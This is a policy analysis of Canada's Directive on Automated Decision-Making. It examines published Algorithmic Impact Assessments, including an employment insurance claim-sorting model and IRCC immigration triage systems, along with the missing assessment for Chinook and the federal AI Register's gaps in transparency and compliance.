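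In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI governance and safety, calls for stricter requirements for advanced AI. It wants mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Departments would bear the burden of proof, whereas under the AIA they describe a system's risks and then receive a list of duties.

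The closest equivalent to a safety case in the fourth review was the proposed summary for TBS, which would require the department to show that its system was fair and effective. But a summary is much less than a safety case, and the 2023 text required monitoring "on a scheduled basis", not continuously. This seems reasonable for much of what the directive covers. A tool that sorts permit applications by complexity does not need as much scrutiny as a reactor. The argument for safety cases is much stronger at Levels III and IV, where mistakes may be hard or impossible to reverse. Adding them there would fit the directive, which already requires more at higher levels.

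## What published assessments show about use in practice

Departments were slow to publish AIAs. In the directive's early days, Research Money, citing the Globe and Mail, reported that only one existed and that the Treasury Board itself had submitted it. By August 2024, there were 22, according to Kaye, nearly half of them for systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC).

Departments have since published at least seven more assessments. Six have records on the Open Government Portal, and the latest is the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026).

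| Published | Department | System |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Canada Border Services Agency | Remote Reporting, a smartphone program with facial recognition |
| May 2025 | Employment and Social Development Canada | Help for student loan borrowers who struggle to repay |
| June 2025 | Employment and Social Development Canada | Inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers |
| August 2025 | IRCC | Facial recognition for passports |
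| October 2025 | Employment and Social Development Canada | AI-generated reports for the Temporary Foreign Worker Program |
| November 2025 | IRCC | Eligibility for study permit extensions |
| March 2026 | Public Services and Procurement Canada | Compensation Virtual Assistant, for federal pay cases |

If no department has withdrawn an assessment, the total is at least 29. The number of systems may be slightly lower, because the 2026 filing could be a reassessment of the pay assistant from April 2024.

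IRCC has published at least ten of the 29 assessments, and Employment and Social Development Canada at least four. Veterans Affairs Canada and Public Services and Procurement Canada have each published at least two. The border agency, the Public Health Agency, Transport Canada, the federal police and TBS have each published at least one. TBS's filing covers Open Government Portal records for Knockri, a staffing pilot.

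The known impact levels are low. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists the department's first seven assessments, all at Level II. The employment insurance model described below is Level I. It is unconfirmed whether any department has published an AIA at Level III or IV. If none has, no system has scored high enough to require that a human make the final decision.

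### The employment insurance model

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, published in April 2024, covers a model that sorts employment insurance claims for recalculation. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as a corrected employment record, and may find that the claimant received too much, too little or the right amount. This work has generated about 300,000 items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

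The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts whether recalculating a terminated or dormant claim would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the claims with no predicted change, leaving officers more time for the others.

The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. Its answers earned these risk points, shown against the 2024 maximums:

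| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **30** | **126** |

The arithmetic is correct. The mitigation answers also add up to the stated score of 29, which is 63% of the 46 points available. That is below the 80% threshold, so nothing was deducted and the current score stayed at 30, which is 23.8% of the maximum and within Level I.

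Three more points would have put the system clearly in Level II. The department rated the decision's effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", which added one point each. If each step up the scale adds one point, rating three of these effects one step higher would have been enough. The department would then have needed a peer review, a GBA Plus and notice to claimants.

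The economic rating is hard to defend. In the department's worst case, the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant is entitled to a higher rate, so someone out of work could lose money they are owed. The department reports that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%", but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. If it means that one in ten claims marked "no change" should have changed, the number of mistakes could be large.

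The department also described the system as partial automation that supports an officer. That description fits the claims that officers review. But if the program closes a claim because the model predicts no change, an officer recalculates it only if a random spot check selects it or the client asks about the file. Level I requires no notice, so a client may not know they have a reason to ask.

Other answers are careless or inconsistent:

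- The department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including why the effects on rights would be small.
- It explained the system's negligible environmental impact by writing that officers could focus on claims that needed attention.
- It answered that the system would connect to other IT systems, then took a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no such connections.
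- It answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations.

Staff can override the model, the system logs overrides, and clients can challenge a decision. The department reported a privacy assessment, bias testing and an audit trail that records the version of the model behind each recommendation. But it had consulted nobody outside government and had no process for controlling access to the system. It also hadn't done a Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus) of the data or published its documents on bias testing.

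All of this is in a 20-page public document, which is a point in favour of the AIA, though Level I requires no outside review.

### Cargo, police evidence and disability benefits

Other departments have used the same form for very different work. According to the Government of Canada, Transport Canada's system evaluates the risk of cargo bound for Canada before it is loaded onto an aircraft. Kaye adds that the threats include explosives. Missing a dangerous package could kill people, while a false alarm might only delay a shipment. The employment insurance model poses no comparable danger to public safety, but its mistakes affect individuals who may never learn of them.

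The federal police assessed Griffeye, a tool that helps categorise images and videos of child sexual exploitation. Sorting evidence in an investigation may not count as an administrative decision, so the police may have done more than the directive required. Veterans Affairs' disability benefits system, which has had a record on the Open Government Portal since January 2024, is a more typical case because it supports decisions about what clients receive.

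Departments can publish much more than the AIA, as IRCC did in its 2025 passport filing. IRCC uses facial recognition to confirm identity and detect fraud, and the Open Government Portal record lists a GBA Plus and a peer review alongside the AIA. An earlier immigration case showed that such documents matter more than additional yes/no answers.

### What immigration lawyers and applicants can learn

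Immigration is a demanding test of the AIA because many of the people affected live abroad and have few other ways to find out how the software works. William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, used IRCC's assessments as the main public source on the systems that affect clients' cases.

In November 2023, IRCC published an AIA for a model that helps assess work permit applications under International Experience Canada, a program for young people. According to the Open Government Portal, the model is meant to streamline eligibility assessments for a subset of applications. IRCC also published the model's GBA Plus report. Tao and other lawyers had requested such reports for other systems with little success, and Tao called the release "unheard of in terms of public disclosure".

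The lawyers learned from the GBA Plus report that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the model categorised applicants. That gives a lawyer something more specific to investigate than an impact level. Tao, who had criticised the AIA process before, described the new openness as a breath of fresh air but still wanted IRCC to disclose more. IRCC has since listed GBA Plus material for the study permit and passport systems as well.

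Das and colleagues examined a different IRCC system, which sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible but cannot refuse anyone. Officers screen every applicant for admissibility and make the final decision, without seeing the system's rules or its analysis of the file. This makes them less likely to defer to the software, but it may also leave them unable to explain why an application went into a slower queue.

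The researchers compared IRCC's AIA and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, with posts from five Reddit forums about immigration. They collected 3,227 posts in September 2025 and used software to group them into 42 topics. They closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the three topics that dealt directly with visitor visas.

The peer review described the model in more detail than the AIA, which gave little information on what features made an application complex. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, praised its transparency and described how developers had handled the small number of refusals in the training data. They also recommended trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain, a choice that an outsider can follow and dispute.

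On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One user said a friend with a four-hour layover and C$1,500 for the stay had been refused a transit visa on financial grounds. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up. The researchers argue that IRCC's documents helped auditors understand the system but did not help applicants understand their results. They also found that the AIA discussed bias testing for gender but did not substantially address nationality or wealth, which applicants suspected mattered.

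The researchers' other main criticism is that delay can itself do harm, and that IRCC's low rating for rights and freedoms does not reflect this. One applicant wanted her parents in Canada before her baby was born, and another planned to apply for a permit because of a time-sensitive job offer. The researchers also point out that automation speeds up routine applications first, so the people with the hardest cases may benefit least.

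This is good evidence that applicants were confused, but much weaker evidence of how the triage system affected them. The researchers did not compare waiting times before and after IRCC introduced it, and applicants could not tell how it had handled their files. The researchers also acknowledge that Reddit users are not a representative sample. Their criticism of the AIA is better supported because it is based on the documents themselves.

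### Why Chinook has no known assessment

IRCC has used Chinook since 2018 to summarize visa files so that officers can process them quickly. Lawyers worried that officers were relying on the summaries and refusing people with generic reasons. According to Das and colleagues, IRCC maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI, and makes no decisions.

None of the seven assessments that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada listed in December 2023 covers Chinook, nor do any of the department's known later filings. Even if Chinook isn't AI, that does not justify the omission, because the directive covers any technology that assists an officer's judgment. Three of the seven systems on the department's list did not use AI.

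IRCC's better argument for not needing an AIA is that Chinook predates the directive's April 2020 cut-off. If IRCC has significantly modified Chinook since then, though, Chinook probably needs one. IRCC could also argue that Chinook only rearranges information. But under TBS's scope guide, the directive covers software that summarises a file for an eligibility officer, so that argument depends on what Chinook leaves out and who decided to leave it out.

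### The AI Register

On 28 November 2025, the government published its first AI Register, a public list of the AI systems that federal institutions use or are testing. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presented the register as a way to show Canadians where and how the government uses AI. The register lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, about 14 times the minimum count of AIAs.

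Most of that difference isn't evidence of a breach of the directive. The register includes chatbots, translation tools and legal research software that may play no part in an administrative decision. It also includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt from the directive. About 44% of the systems were still in development and didn't yet need a published AIA, which is required before a system goes into production. The register is also limited to AI, while an AIA can cover simple automation.

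*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in the register and found that 86% of the systems were for government employees and 21% used personal information. About 39%, or roughly 160 systems, were in production. That is still more than five times the number of known AIAs, but the register does not show how many of the 160 fall within the directive's scope.

The researchers were most concerned that departments rarely explained in their entries how staff learned to use a system, how often it made mistakes or what officers did with its output. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook does not appear on the register by name.

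Das and colleagues also found few completed AIAs among the register's entries and suggested a gap between the rules and practice. They cite a separate project, the Tracking Automated Government register from the Starling Centre at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had public government assessments. Both lists can include tools that never needed an AIA, so neither figure is a compliance rate. Calculating one would require applying the directive's scope tests to each system.

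The way the register was compiled helps explain its thin entries. According to the OECD, the government assembled this early version from existing sources, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) then sent the data to departments for verification, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. A system that appeared in none of those sources could easily have been left out unless its department added it.

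The action plan calls for a register with information on training data, quality assurance, bias, privacy and security. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat committed to publishing a second version by the end of 2026, and its officials reported in June that drafting was on schedule. Missing assessments would be much easier to find if the register had a field stating whether each system needs an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, with a link to the assessment or the reason none is needed.

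### Missing, late and outdated assessments

Official evidence on compliance is sparse and mostly favourable. In its 2023 reply, IRCC stated that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach of the directive. It had also received a perfect score on the directive questions in the Management Accountability Framework, which TBS uses to assess how departments are run. These results are mildly reassuring, but an outsider cannot tell from either of them whether anyone checked the answers in an AIA against the system.

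In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, TBS staff members Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed periodic review and the timing of AIA publication among the directive's challenges and risks. The 2023 rule requiring publication before production makes it easier to identify a late assessment, but only if the public knows when the system went live.

Outdated assessments are even harder to spot because the portal's "modified" dates don't reliably indicate whether departments have carried out their scheduled reviews. Records from at least five organisations, including those for ArriveCAN's vaccination check and the employment insurance model, have "modified" dates between 20 and 22 November 2024, as does an unrelated dataset on work permits. This looks like a bulk update to the portal rather than a coordinated review of the assessments.

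The employment insurance assessment is a good candidate for review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's (TBS) *Question Period Note* (2026) still listed work on recalculation backlogs among the government's uses of AI in June 2026. The department used the old form, and in a new assessment it would have to answer the questions about bias and proxies that TBS added in 2025.

Deshaies of TBS told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years, though their quality varied. IT departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies thought technical staff might lack the background to judge human rights effects or legal questions. TBS now recommends mixed teams and offers monthly virtual meetings, presentations and feedback on drafts. Hall credited this broader approach with improving IRCC's assessments.

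The advice is sensible, and IRCC's recent publication of supporting documents is consistent with Hall's view. But consulting more people does not guarantee better answers. The employment insurance team reported consulting legal services, privacy officials, program policy staff and data governance experts, yet the department published an assessment in which the same paragraph appears six times.
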